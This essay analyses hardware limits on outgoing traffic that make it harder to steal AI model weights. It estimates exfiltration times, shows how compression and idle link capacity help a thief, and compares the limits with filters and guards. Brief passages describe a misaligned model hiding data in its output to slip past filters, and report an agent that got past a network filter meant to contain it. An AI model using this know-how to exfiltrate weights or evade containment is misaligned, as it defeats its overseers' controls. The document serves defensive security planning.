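3. Most of the tokens a model processes are ones it reads, such as questions and documents, and these don't have to leave the data centre.
4. The number of tokens the model writes should therefore be roughly comparable to its number of parameters.

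Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with one trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose that it writes a tenth of the tokens it processes, a share that one researcher on inference verification estimated from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Over 180 days, the argument then gives these results for a 1 TB file of weights:

| Tokens processed in use, compared with training | Output as plain text | Time to copy the weights | Output at 2 bits per token | Time to copy the weights |
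|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 TB | 23 days | 0.5 TB | 360 days |
| 10 times | 80 TB | 2.3 days | 5 TB | 36 days |
| 100 times | 800 TB | 5.4 hours | 50 TB | 3.6 days |

The range Greenblatt allowed therefore includes both a limit that works very well and one that is nearly useless. His 25% odds for a cheap, strong guarantee depended on the company being near the top of this table. His 60% odds for a useful line of defence didn't depend on the company's place in the table, because he expected a thief to have trouble using most of the link even if R was well above 1.

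### The argument in 2026

Developers often ignore the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, especially for small models. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, or about 4,700 per parameter. Training a small model for longer makes sense because it is cheaper to run, which matters more as usage grows. Greenblatt expected this for cheaper models and limited his argument to a company's best model. Even for that model, he conceded that the assumption might be off by a factor of about ten.

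The common mixture-of-experts design helps the defender. A model of this kind uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have far more parameters than its compute per token suggests, and a thief has to copy all of them.

The step about usage has held up less well. Greenblatt guessed that GPT-6 would have 100 TB of weights. As an example of an obviously massive amount of text, he imagined it writing a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. At the 0.1 bits per token he hoped compression would reach, the books would take up only 10 TB. At the 2 bits per token that current compression can achieve, they would take up 200 TB, twice the size he guessed for the weights. If a tenth of the tokens that Google processes are output, its models now write 800 trillion tokens in two and a half months.

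Greenblatt has since called the strategy "somewhat less compelling". He saw developers, particularly OpenAI, moving towards smaller models, and thought long reasoning gave them more incentive to do this because it makes every answer more expensive. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, sending the weights over a 1 Mbit/s link would take just over nine days.

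He also pointed out that the reasoning doesn't have to be sent to users, which makes up for part of this. He thought that o1 and o3, with their reasoning included, probably used more computation for each token the user sees than GPT-4 did when it came out. A company with a fixed number of chips would then send out less text, even with a smaller model. Another commentator replied that model sizes would grow again from 2026. Outsiders can't check this for companies that keep the sizes of their best models secret.

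### Published token volumes

Companies are more open about total usage. Google processed about 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase in two years, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026). Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May. By October it handled nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

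ByteDance reported 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models in June, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, according to ifeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). For Anthropic there is only an outside estimate of 10 to 20 trillion a day, in OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?*. That estimate is the company's estimated daily API revenue, about $103 million, divided by an assumed average price, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

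| Developer | Tokens processed a day | Size at 4 bytes per token | Output, if a tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, everything, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 427 TB | 43 TB |
| Google, API only, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 184 TB | 18 TB |
| ByteDance, June 2026 | 180 trillion | 720 TB | 72 TB |
| Anthropic, outside estimate, mid-2026 | 10–20 trillion | 40–80 TB | 4–8 TB |

The totals in the last column are many times the size of a 1 TB model for every company, but they don't measure what has to leave one weight enclave. They cover all of a company's data centres and all of its models, including small ones that need little protection. They probably also include hidden reasoning. The one-tenth share may be too high for agents, which reread the growing transcript at every step.

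Some of the tokens aren't text either. A minute of 720p video takes more than a million tokens, according to HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國*. At 4 bytes each, those tokens would come to 4 MB, but a minute of video at a modest 2.5 Mbit/s is about 19 MB. So the table understates how much data ByteDance sends out if much of its traffic is video.

Suppose Google's strongest model has one trillion parameters and handles a tenth of the company's tokens. It would process about 1,900 trillion tokens in 180 days, or 96 times the amount of training data recommended under the Chinchilla rule. That puts it in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a thief needs under four days even if the company compresses its output. If the model were ten times larger, with ten times as much training text, it would be in the middle row. The strongest model's size and share of the traffic therefore matter more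 than the company's total traffic.

### One day's text, one model

According to a researcher who worked on inference verification, OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and a frontier model is about 1 TB, so an output limit that lets all the text through would delay a thief by about one day.

The figure for text is plausible, though probably too low by now. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 530 GB at 4 bytes a token. Brown and colleagues get a similar ratio using round numbers. They assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text from a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. That is 3 TB of text a day, compared with 3.6 TB of weights at two bytes per parameter.

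Companies split their traffic across several data centres, so each site can have a lower output limit. If ten data centres share 1 TB a day equally, each needs a limit of only 100 GB a day, and a thief who has broken into one of them needs ten days to copy 1 TB of weights. But a thief who controls all ten can copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a day. Data centres that run the same software probably share the same weaknesses, so a company can't rely on the other nine staying secure after one is breached. Each site also holds a complete copy of the weights, which gives a thief more places to try.

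Another reply is that a thief who used the whole link would block every legitimate response, and customers would notice almost at once. Using a tenth of the link would cause less disruption but take ten times as long. The researcher agreed, and described the limit as a backstop that gives the company time to respond. Otherwise, an intruder who controls thousands of servers could send a small piece of the weights from each and finish before anyone reacts. The limit stretches the theft to days or weeks, which gives monitoring a chance to stop it, or to slow it until newer models have made the stolen one obsolete.

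The amount a thief can take unnoticed depends on how much of the link is normally idle. Traffic varies during the day, so a company that limits only speed has to allow for the busiest hour. If that hour is three times as busy as the average, two-thirds of the link's capacity is idle over the day, and a thief can use it without displacing any answers. A better design allows short bursts but also caps the daily total. The cap can be close to what the company really sends, which leaves much less room for stolen data.

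### Public services and internal research

These arguments are about services with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company that uses its models for its own research, because they expect the value of such models to come increasingly from that work rather than from sales. The research network they propose is air-gapped, so a company that followed the draft would have to serve its customers with other models, kept elsewhere under weaker protection.

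This greatly affects R. In the running example, the agents write 518 GB a day, or 93 times the weights over 180 days. If only one token in ten leaves, at 2 bits each, the total falls to 0.58 times the weights. If Anthropic served all its customers from a single 1 TB model with the same compression, the outside estimate implies output of 250 to 500 GB a day, so a thief would need two to four days to extract the weights. Keeping half the output inside as reasoning would double that time. If the protected model also handled only a fifth of the traffic, the theft would take 20 to 40 days. For a public service, several favourable assumptions would have to hold together for the theft to take even a month.

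Images and sound make a public service even harder to protect. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user who receives ten pages of text and one image a day gets 51 times as much data as one who receives only the text. Half an hour of speech a day raises this to about 1,000 times. They suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech. The language model could then send a short text description across the boundary, and a less valuable model outside could draw the picture. This wouldn't work for a model that generates the image itself, unless the company accepted a worse picture from another model.

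A research company can also control what leaves the enclave by making its agents wait, shortening their reports or moving a task inside, whereas a customer who has paid for a long answer expects to receive it. But internal output will grow as AI does more of the research. Under the assumptions above, a million agents running on a model of the same size would need a 10 Mbit/s link, and R would rise from 0.58 to about 19.

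### How far a thief can shrink the weights

The calculations so far assume that the thief sends the weights at their full size of 1 TB. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to run fast. A thief only needs to end up with a working model, and can spend time and computing power repairing it after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much further the weights can shrink under this looser requirement.

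Their best result was on Qwen2-1.5B. They reduced its weights from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call a 16-fold reduction, although it is closer to 14-fold. They then trained the compressed model on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 54.9%, compared with 56.5% for the original. When they gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored about as well as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights and not the additional training.

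The result for the larger Qwen2-7B was much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, and it lost five points even at 3.01 bits. At that size, the method did no better than an existing one designed for running models efficiently. However, the researchers repaired this model with only a twentieth as much text as they used for the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect larger models are easier to compress, because Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter. Their suggested 160-fold reduction is based on that result, but they didn't test whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions.

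The weights in the running example already take up only 8 bits per parameter, so part of the saving is already used up. Reducing them to 1.15 bits makes c, the compression factor in the formula for the time a theft takes, about 7 instead of 14. With a trillion parameters, every bit per parameter takes 11.6 days to cross a 1 Mbit/s link:

| Bits per parameter | Evidence for quality (MMLU) | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 0.3 Mbit/s |
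|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The running example, no further compression | 93 days | 309 days |
| 3.01 | 7 billion parameters, 70.5% to 65.5% | 35 days | 116 days |
| 1.52 | 7 billion parameters, 70.5% to 48.5% | 18 days | 59 days |
| 1.15 | 1.5 billion parameters, 56.5% to 54.9% | 13 days | 44 days |
| 0.58 | 1.5 billion parameters, 56.5% to 48.4% | 6.7 days | 22 days |
| 0.1 | 70 billion parameters, no test of the model's answers | 1.2 days | 3.9 days |

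A company should plan for 13 days rather than 93 at 1 Mbit/s, because the thief chooses how much to compress and can do far more to repair the compressed model than these researchers did. The last row points to a possible risk that should be tested in a proper experiment. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of performance on long research tasks, where small errors add up, so compression might damage a leading model's most valuable abilities more than its general knowledge.

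Brown and colleagues also calculated how compression would affect theft through a public service. They assume a thief who controls 200,000 user accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output those accounts receive. If the service sends only text, copying the 3.6 TB model would take 6,000 days, or about 190 with the weights compressed to a thirty-second of their original size. If the service also sends images, compression cuts the time from 118 days to less than four. Their headline claim that compression turns months into days therefore holds for the service with images but not for the text-only one.

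They assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the text-only thief about a 0.25% chance of success without compression and 83% with it. Both numbers depend heavily on that assumption. The thief also uses far more of the output than inference verification would allow if it worked as well as in Rinberg and colleagues' tests. Compression to a thirty-second of the original size leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly below the range of the MMLU tests. Brown and colleagues report that a model keeps some of its ability at that level, but their only quality tests below 0.58 bits measured how well small models predict text.

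A company can't do much to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this would lengthen a theft by only 3% to 10%, from 13 days to 14 or 15. They also tried a defence similar to the reshuffling that Greenblatt described, and found that a thief could easily restore a single layer to a usable form. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so reshuffling may still be worthwhile. They recommend hiding an identifying mark in the weights, which could show when and where a theft happened but wouldn't slow it.

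### Anthropic's limit and the missing threshold

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the secure systems that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures, and considered them more experimental than the rest. It gave no figure for the limit.

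The limit wasn't yet low enough to do what Greenblatt had in mind. Anthropic expected its rates to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. Until then, unusual traffic could alert security staff, who could block it. The company also said the work had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks in general. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limit as preparation for this.

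These measures were meant to stop criminals, activists and ordinary insiders. Anthropic excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company, which are the attacks the SL5 draft is meant to address. It also required partners that run its models to have equivalent security, but the examples it listed for them did not include outbound limits. A thief can choose which copy of the weights to steal, so the fastest outbound link at any site with a copy, including a partner's, determines how quickly the weights could be stolen.

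Industry security staff have continued to work on the idea. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Under the draft, each company still chooses its own rate.

A company can calculate its output limit once it has decided how long a theft must take. Suppose a thief can compress the trillion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. To make the theft take 180 days, assuming it is never detected, the company would need a limit of about 0.07 Mbit/s. At 2 bits per token, each of its 30,000 agents could then send out 1.2 tokens a second, or about one in every 40 that it writes. If the company were confident of stopping any theft within a week, the limit could be 1.9 Mbit/s, 26 times as high. Confidence in detection therefore makes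 more difference to how much the company can send out than better compression of its output is likely to make.

To determine whether a limit is practical, outsiders would need to know the stored size of the protected model, how much text it sends out each day, and the traffic at the busiest site during the busiest hour. The daily figure would need to separate internal use from public services and exclude hidden reasoning. Developers have all of these figures in their records. They would have to run an experiment to learn how far their best model can shrink before it stops being worth stealing, which outsiders can't do without the weights.

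## What users and researchers lose when only part of the output leaves

At a limit of 1 Mbit/s and without compression, each agent in the running example can send out one of every 48 tokens it writes. The company loses something by withholding the other 47 only if someone would have read them. People read a model's working to find out why something went wrong, to check that an answer is justified, or to reuse work the model has already done. Sometimes they browse it and notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about. A shorter output makes all of these harder, some more than others.

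### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. The agent's record may run to hundreds of steps, and according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a single early decision may have caused the failure. A report that covers only how the run ended would omit that decision.

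*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much the diagnosis of agent failures depends on what the record contains. It used 312 generated records of agents that had to update one ticket, document or order. In 216 of them, one component chose a reference that was valid but pointed to the wrong item. The mistake became visible only several steps later, when the agent updated that item and a final check found the mismatch. Five leading language models tried to identify the step where the mistake began. With the full record, they succeeded in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only metadata, such as the type and status of each step, they could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time.

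The most important part of the record was each component's decisions. When Zhu and Pu removed only the decisions, no model found the origin of any failure. This is partly because they created the failures in pairs that look identical without the decisions, whereas real failures usually leave more clues. The result is still useful to a company with an enclave, because decisions are short. Sending out 20 tokens about each decision in a 300-step run would take 6,000 tokens, well within the 41,700 available for one experiment.

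The models also guessed too often. Some records fitted two causes equally well, and the correct response was to decline to choose. Stricter instructions about evidence reduced the rate of unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still named a single cause every time. An engineer who asks a model to diagnose a failure from a reduced log may therefore get a confident answer that the log doesn't support.

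In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 naturally occurring failures from three agent systems that answered questions, searched the web and repaired software. A diagnostic agent given complete records and the correct answer to each task found the decisive step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs to each step and the description of the system, it found that step in 17% of cases. The researchers also re-examined 184 failures from an earlier collection and judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of them from the agents' outputs alone.

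Those reduced records still included everything the agents had written, far more than a summary would. But a 30% success rate means that even a full record often doesn't reveal the cause. The enclave also has an advantage over this experiment, because many of the missing inputs would be test results and files from the research network. Engineers there already have these and can compare them with a list of the agent's decisions.

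### A failed training run on one page

Training is harder to diagnose from outside the enclave because nearly all of the run's data stays inside. Suppose the company is fine-tuning its trillion-parameter model. After 14,200 steps, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) suddenly rises and doesn't recover. A model inside the enclave sends the engineer a 500-word report of about 2.7 kB. The report lists the settings and the loss at every thousandth step, and identifies the step where the trouble began and the last version of the weights saved before it. It also records that no hardware alarm went off and gives the probable cause as a learning rate that was too high.

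From this page, the engineer can confirm that the run failed, compare its settings with those of the last successful run and choose a point to restart from. She can't tell whether the diagnosis is right. A high learning rate can make the loss jump like this, but so can a damaged batch of training text or an accelerator that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. If she restarts with a lower learning rate and the real cause is the accelerator, she may lose several more days before she finds out.

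A few measurements would help her tell these causes apart. The sizes below are assumptions, but most of the measurements are small:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page report | When the run failed | 2.7 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| Size of the gradient in each of 100 layers, over 200 steps | Whether the trouble began in one part of the model | 80 kB | 0.6 seconds |
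| One check value from each of 10,000 accelerators, over 200 steps | Whether one accelerator disagrees with the rest | 8 MB | 64 seconds |
| Training text for 20 steps, at 4 million tokens a step | Whether the text was damaged | 320 MB | 43 minutes |
| Full gradient for one step | Details that the smaller measurements miss | 4 TB | 370 days |

The outbound limit rules out only the last of these. Even the training text may not have to leave, because it came from outside the enclave, which can send the text's position in the dataset instead. The engineer's main difficulty is that she has to know what to ask for, and the training program must already have recorded it. If nobody set the program to save check values from the accelerators, she would have to repeat part of the run.

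A full gradient has to stay inside the enclave, so a researcher can study it only with code that the company has tested and signed. The accelerators may sit idle while she waits for approval. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 idle accelerators would cost $480,000 a day.

### Errors that a summary introduces

Agents rely on summaries too. When an agent's record becomes too long to reread, its software may replace the older part with a summary that the agent works from. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) used language models to trace 44 failed runs and check whether the action responsible for each failure had come from a summary. In one run, the summary recorded $531.00 against a person's name. The amount didn't match the transactions the agent had read earlier, but the agent used it in its final sum. In another, the summary added an instruction to report a transaction, so the agent gave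 a number in reply to a task that expected no answer.

A second round of tracing agreed with the first in all 44 runs about whether the harmful action came from the summary, and in 40 of them about whether the original record supported it. The two examples therefore seem to be reliable evidence that a summary can add errors as well as omit facts. They don't show how often this happens in normal use, because every run in the group had failed.

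Summaries can also improve a model's work. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) compared a model that reasoned in one long stretch with versions that regularly cleared the old reasoning and continued from a short text. On mathematics problems, accuracy soon levelled off when the model reasoned in one stretch, and some runs got stuck repeating text. In a 4-billion-parameter model, clearing the old reasoning almost eliminated this repetition, even when the short text was just a copy of the most recent tokens. Accuracy depended on what the short text contained, and the results suggested that trained summaries kept more of what the model needed to continue.

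A summary that helps a model finish a calculation may not help a person check it. The model can finish without a record of the approaches it tried and rejected, but a reviewer may want to know why it rejected them.

The loss of reuse is still the easiest of these to avoid, because the protected model can go back to the original text inside the enclave. The summary has to replace the original only when people or weaker models outside take over the work.

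### Checking that an answer is justified

A reviewer who judges an answer by reading a summary of the reasoning trace needs the summary to match the trace and the trace to reflect how the model reached its answer.

Commercial summaries don't always meet the first condition. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared them with the full reasoning for 33 solutions to competition mathematics problems, and one summary covered only the formatting of the answer.

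The second condition can fail even when the reviewer has the whole trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers cut models' reasoning short at different steps and looked at the final answers. Some steps seemed to come after the model had settled on its answer. Cutting the reasoning there preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it at comparable steps elsewhere, which suggests that many of those steps were commentary and did not help produce the answer. The researchers don't conclude that long reasoning is useless, since a model's preferred answer sometimes changes partway through a hard task.

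Even a perfect summary of such a trace would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A company that keeps reasoning inside the enclave gives up somewhat less than it might seem, because the trace was never a complete explanation. Reviewers can also check many answers without a trace by running the code, working through the proof or opening the document that the model cited. These checks establish whether an answer is right, which is usually what the reader wants to know, and a quotation with a page number takes far less bandwidth than several thousand tokens of reasoning. The checks help much less with a recommendation or a forecast, which the reader must judge mostly by the argument for it.

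### What developers missed when Google hid the reasoning

In 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Users described what they had lost in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One wrote that the raw reasoning had often revealed that the model had misunderstood a request, and sometimes that it had failed to process a document but answered as if it had found it. Another could no longer see the model's wrong assumptions and correct them, and a third considered the raw reasoning almost essential for adjusting prompts.

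The unread document is a good example of a problem nobody had thought to ask about. The user presumably assumed the model had read the file, and nothing in the answer indicated that it hadn't.

The thread is weak evidence of how many people the change affected, because satisfied users had little reason to post. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. Few app users may have read it, but developers were using it to find faults. Google's staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

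Google promised better summaries and earlier notice of future changes. Its product lead also pointed developers to a new feature, thought signatures, which are encrypted versions of the reasoning. A developer's software sends the signature back with the next request so that the model can continue a task that involves tools, but people still can't read the reasoning. Thought signatures would also suit an enclave badly, because encrypted data doesn't compress and a four-byte identifier for text stored inside the enclave would do the same job. The product lead thought access to raw reasoning might one day become a critical requirement, as models do more of their work while reasoning.

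An AI company could recover some chance discoveries by sending out a random sample of complete traces. A daily sample of 1,000 traces, each 2,700 tokens long, would take up 10.8 MB, a thousandth of what a 1 Mbit/s link can carry in a day. Reading them all would take about 135 hours, so reading time would limit the sample size long before bandwidth did. A fault that occurs in one trace in 50 would show up quickly. A fault that occurs in one trace in 10,000 would appear in the sample about once every ten days, and a reader would have to recognise it.

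### How secure research environments release results

Organisations that hold confidential health and statistical records have long kept the data inside and released only results. Researchers analyse the records on the organisation's own computers, and staff check the results before release. British institutions call this a trusted research environment. The UK's Office for National Statistics has one of the largest. It can serve more than 5,000 researchers on over 800 projects, and two people independently check every output, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*.

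Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researcher runs the analysis and chooses which results to submit.
2. A checker looks for anything that might reveal a fact about an identifiable person, such as a table entry that covers only two patients.
3. If the results pass, a second checker looks at them.
4. The checkers release the results or explain what the researcher has to change.

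Green and colleagues advise researchers to submit only the statistics, not whole papers. They also advise against accepting unrestricted log files, which are hard to read and mix the results a researcher wants with intermediate ones. An AI company would face the same difficulty, because after a failure an engineer often most needs the messy log that is hardest to check.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022 on OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records. Half of the requests had five files or fewer. Checkers replied to 49% within two days and 91% within seven. When they timed 75 of the reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour. Most of the delay was therefore waiting time. If the checkers asked for changes, the researcher waited longer for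 the results.

The Bennett Institute's figures don't include refusals. Green and colleagues say data services haven't agreed on which measures to collect beyond response times, and they worry that checkers have an incentive to be too cautious. The evidence so far, however, suggests that checking doesn't block useful results.

Software could do some of the checking. DARE UK's *SACRO* describes the usual two expert checkers as a significant expense and a possible bottleneck for researchers. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, reports that one Scottish data centre tried their checking tool on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The tool handles common types of statistics, so people still have to judge unusual results.

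UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen without such checks. Researchers sometimes accidentally published its data along with their code. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to have it removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Interia's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci*. By then, most researchers had to work on its online platform, but nobody checked the results they downloaded. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese shopping site offered UK Biobank data for sale. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). UK Biobank (2026) found that in two of the three cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account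 to export the data.

UK Biobank first responded by suspending access while it prepared a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. It later decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that more than 20,000 researchers lost access. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) planned to let researchers back in from September without downloads, then add manual checks with limited capacity, and automate the checks by early 2027. He extended every project by six months to make up for the disruption. An AI company that imposed an outbound limit before it had tools for working inside the enclave could expect similar delays.

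### Where the comparison fails

Even a small leak of health records can do harm. If each volunteer's record took up 20 bytes, the records of all 500,000 would fit in 10 MB and could leave over a 1 Mbit/s link in 80 seconds. A size limit therefore can't protect them, and somebody has to check what each file contains. A thief who wants model weights needs a large part of a very large file, and a 2.7 kB report can hold almost none of it. A company can therefore protect its weights without having a person approve each report, which avoids a wait of several days. It would need that approval only if it also wanted to protect small secrets, such as a training method.

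The health researchers' procedure for checking results couldn't be used at full scale here. OpenSAFELY was receiving just over 40 requests a month by late 2022, while the agents in the running example could finish 65,000 experiments a day. Checking each result once, at ten minutes each, would take about 10,800 hours a day, or the full-time work of 1,350 people.

The comparison is more useful as evidence about working conditions. Researchers have completed many studies without taking the raw records away, because they could explore those records freely on the organisation's computers. Green and colleagues also recommend letting project members share their screens, which helps them work and reduces the number of intermediate results they ask to release. But some data services ban this because they regard screen sharing as an unauthorised way for data to leave.

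### Reading the full record inside the enclave

Under a strict limit, nothing has to be lost as long as the full record stays inside the enclave, where authorised reviewers can read it. Text takes little space to store, but training data such as full gradients is too large to keep for long, so the company has to decide what to delete and will sometimes delete something it later needs.

Access is a bigger problem. If reviewers have to visit the building, each of them needs clearance and has to travel, and the engineer who best understands a failed run may not have clearance. Access is harder still for outside auditors, because the company they are auditing decides whether to admit them and what to show them.

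Reading traces from outside the enclave takes little bandwidth if the enclave sends text rather than images of a screen. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 180 bits a second, so a thousand people reading at once would use 0.18 Mbit/s without compression. A limit of 0.07 Mbit/s would support nearly 400 readers, but would leave no room for the agents' own output. An outbound limit therefore does little to stop people from reading, but it prevents them from downloading logs in bulk to analyse with their own programs.

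That matters because hardly anyone reads a long log from beginning to end, which would take about 100 hours for a record of 2 million tokens. Engineers search it, plot numbers from it and compare it with earlier runs, and each result changes what they want to look at next. Approved tools inside the enclave can do some of this, but new code for any other analysis has to wait for testing and a signature. If every question takes a day, an investigation with ten questions takes two working weeks instead of an afternoon.

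Much of this delay comes from the rule on signed code. A larger outbound limit would not remove that delay unless she could export the logs. Greenblatt's intermediate data centre would help more, because engineers there could write new code as they worked, but the logs would be easier to steal there than in the enclave.

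## Which thefts a smaller output prevents

Shorter reports make the weights harder to steal because they let the company install a slower link out of the enclave. Shortening the reports doesn't slow a thief by itself, because the program that removes reasoning from them controls only what the company's own software sends. An intruder who has taken over the machines in the enclave can bypass that program and send whatever the link will carry. The drawback for staff outside the enclave is that they get shorter reports and their investigations take longer.

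In SC-7(10), Thiergart and colleagues rely on the hardware cap to stop the weights from leaving, and treat shorter output as a way to work within that cap.

### Why the limit has to come down too

Suppose the company keeps nine tokens in ten inside the enclave but leaves the link at 48 Mbit/s in case it needs the capacity later. A thief who takes over the whole link can still copy the weights in 1.9 days. Avoiding attention also becomes easier, because when the link was full, every stolen bit delayed an answer. Now nine-tenths of the link is idle, and a thief can use that capacity to copy the weights in 2.1 days without delaying anyone.

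| Link | Honest output | Time to copy 1 TB with the whole link | Time using only idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Mbit/s | 48 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | No idle capacity |
| 48 Mbit/s | 4.8 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 2.1 days |
| 4.8 Mbit/s | 4.8 Mbit/s | 19 days | No idle capacity |
| 1 Mbit/s | 0.3 Mbit/s | 93 days | 132 days |
| 0.3 Mbit/s | 0.3 Mbit/s | 309 days | No idle capacity |

These times are for uncompressed weights. If the thief compresses the weights, all the times shrink by the same factor, so the comparison between the rows still holds.

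Trimming the output without lowering the limit still helps somewhat with monitoring. If staff expect 4.8 Mbit/s and the counters show 48, something is clearly wrong. But they would have to notice and cut the link within two days.

Filtering protects better against an attacker who can influence the model's words but doesn't control the machines that handle them. A misaligned model would start in that position. Such an attacker can hide data in ordinary-looking text, but shorter text can hide less. If a working filter discards nine tokens in ten, the attacker can send out about nine-tenths less hidden data, even if the link stays as fast as before.

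After lowering the limit, the company also has to resist raising it again. An engineer with a failed training run may want 320 MB of training text by the evening and ask for a temporary exception. If a manager can grant it from a keyboard, so can an intruder with the manager's password. With the slow cable Greenblatt proposed in his post for Redwood Research, someone would have to enter a guarded building and replace equipment to raise the limit. That would inconvenience the engineer, but it would prevent an intruder with only network access from raising the limit.

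### Checking content and limiting rate

Designers of military computers faced a similar problem decades ago. One machine might hold both secret and unclassified files, and a hostile program with access to the secret files could try to signal to a program without that access. It might signal a 1 by making the other program wait and a 0 by letting it continue at once. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) defines a covert channel as a communication channel that exists in a computer system contrary to the system's design.

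US government guidance from the 1980s and 1990s recommended three responses to a covert channel: remove it, slow it down, or record its use for investigation. Recording was unreliable because a spy could encrypt the message and disguise the signals as normal activity. Slowing the channel worked regardless of what the message contained.

Agencies used guards for ordinary traffic between classified networks. *Security Issues When Data Traverses Information Domains*, a paper on guards in US government networks, defines a guard as one or more components placed between networks to protect them and the information that passes between them. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* (Smith, 2015), which draws largely on Canadian defence material, describes how a guard reassembles packets into a complete message and searches it for forbidden words and embedded files. The guard then passes the message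 on, redirects it, drops it or holds it for investigation.

A guard can stop an employee from accidentally emailing a secret document, but it is much weaker against someone trying to deceive it. Smith considers automated checks fast and consistent but easy for a person to get around, and says data hidden in images, sound or video can be almost impossible to detect. He contrasts this with a data diode. Nothing can leave through the diode even if an attacker controls everything on the protected side, because its guarantee doesn't depend on recognising bad data.

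An outbound limit offers the same kind of guarantee as a data diode, but lets up to a fixed amount of data out. A program that summarises reasoning or extracts answers is closer to a guard.

### What survives a break-in

The protection that a filter gives depends heavily on where it runs:

| Control | What it still guarantees if an intruder controls every machine in the enclave | What could defeat it |
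|---|---|---|
| Filter program on an enclave machine | Nothing | The intruder switches it off or sends data around it |
| Separate simple device at the boundary | Every message has the permitted form and length | A flaw in the device, or data hidden within the permitted form |
| Hardware limit | The total data sent stays below the cap | A flaw in the hardware, or a route that it doesn't count |

A filter on an enclave machine is the easiest to build, because it can use the enclave's computing power and read the full text. It is adequate for saving bandwidth, but it shouldn't count as a defence against someone who has taken over the enclave, because that person also controls the filter. AI agents can also get past filters. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter meant to contain it.

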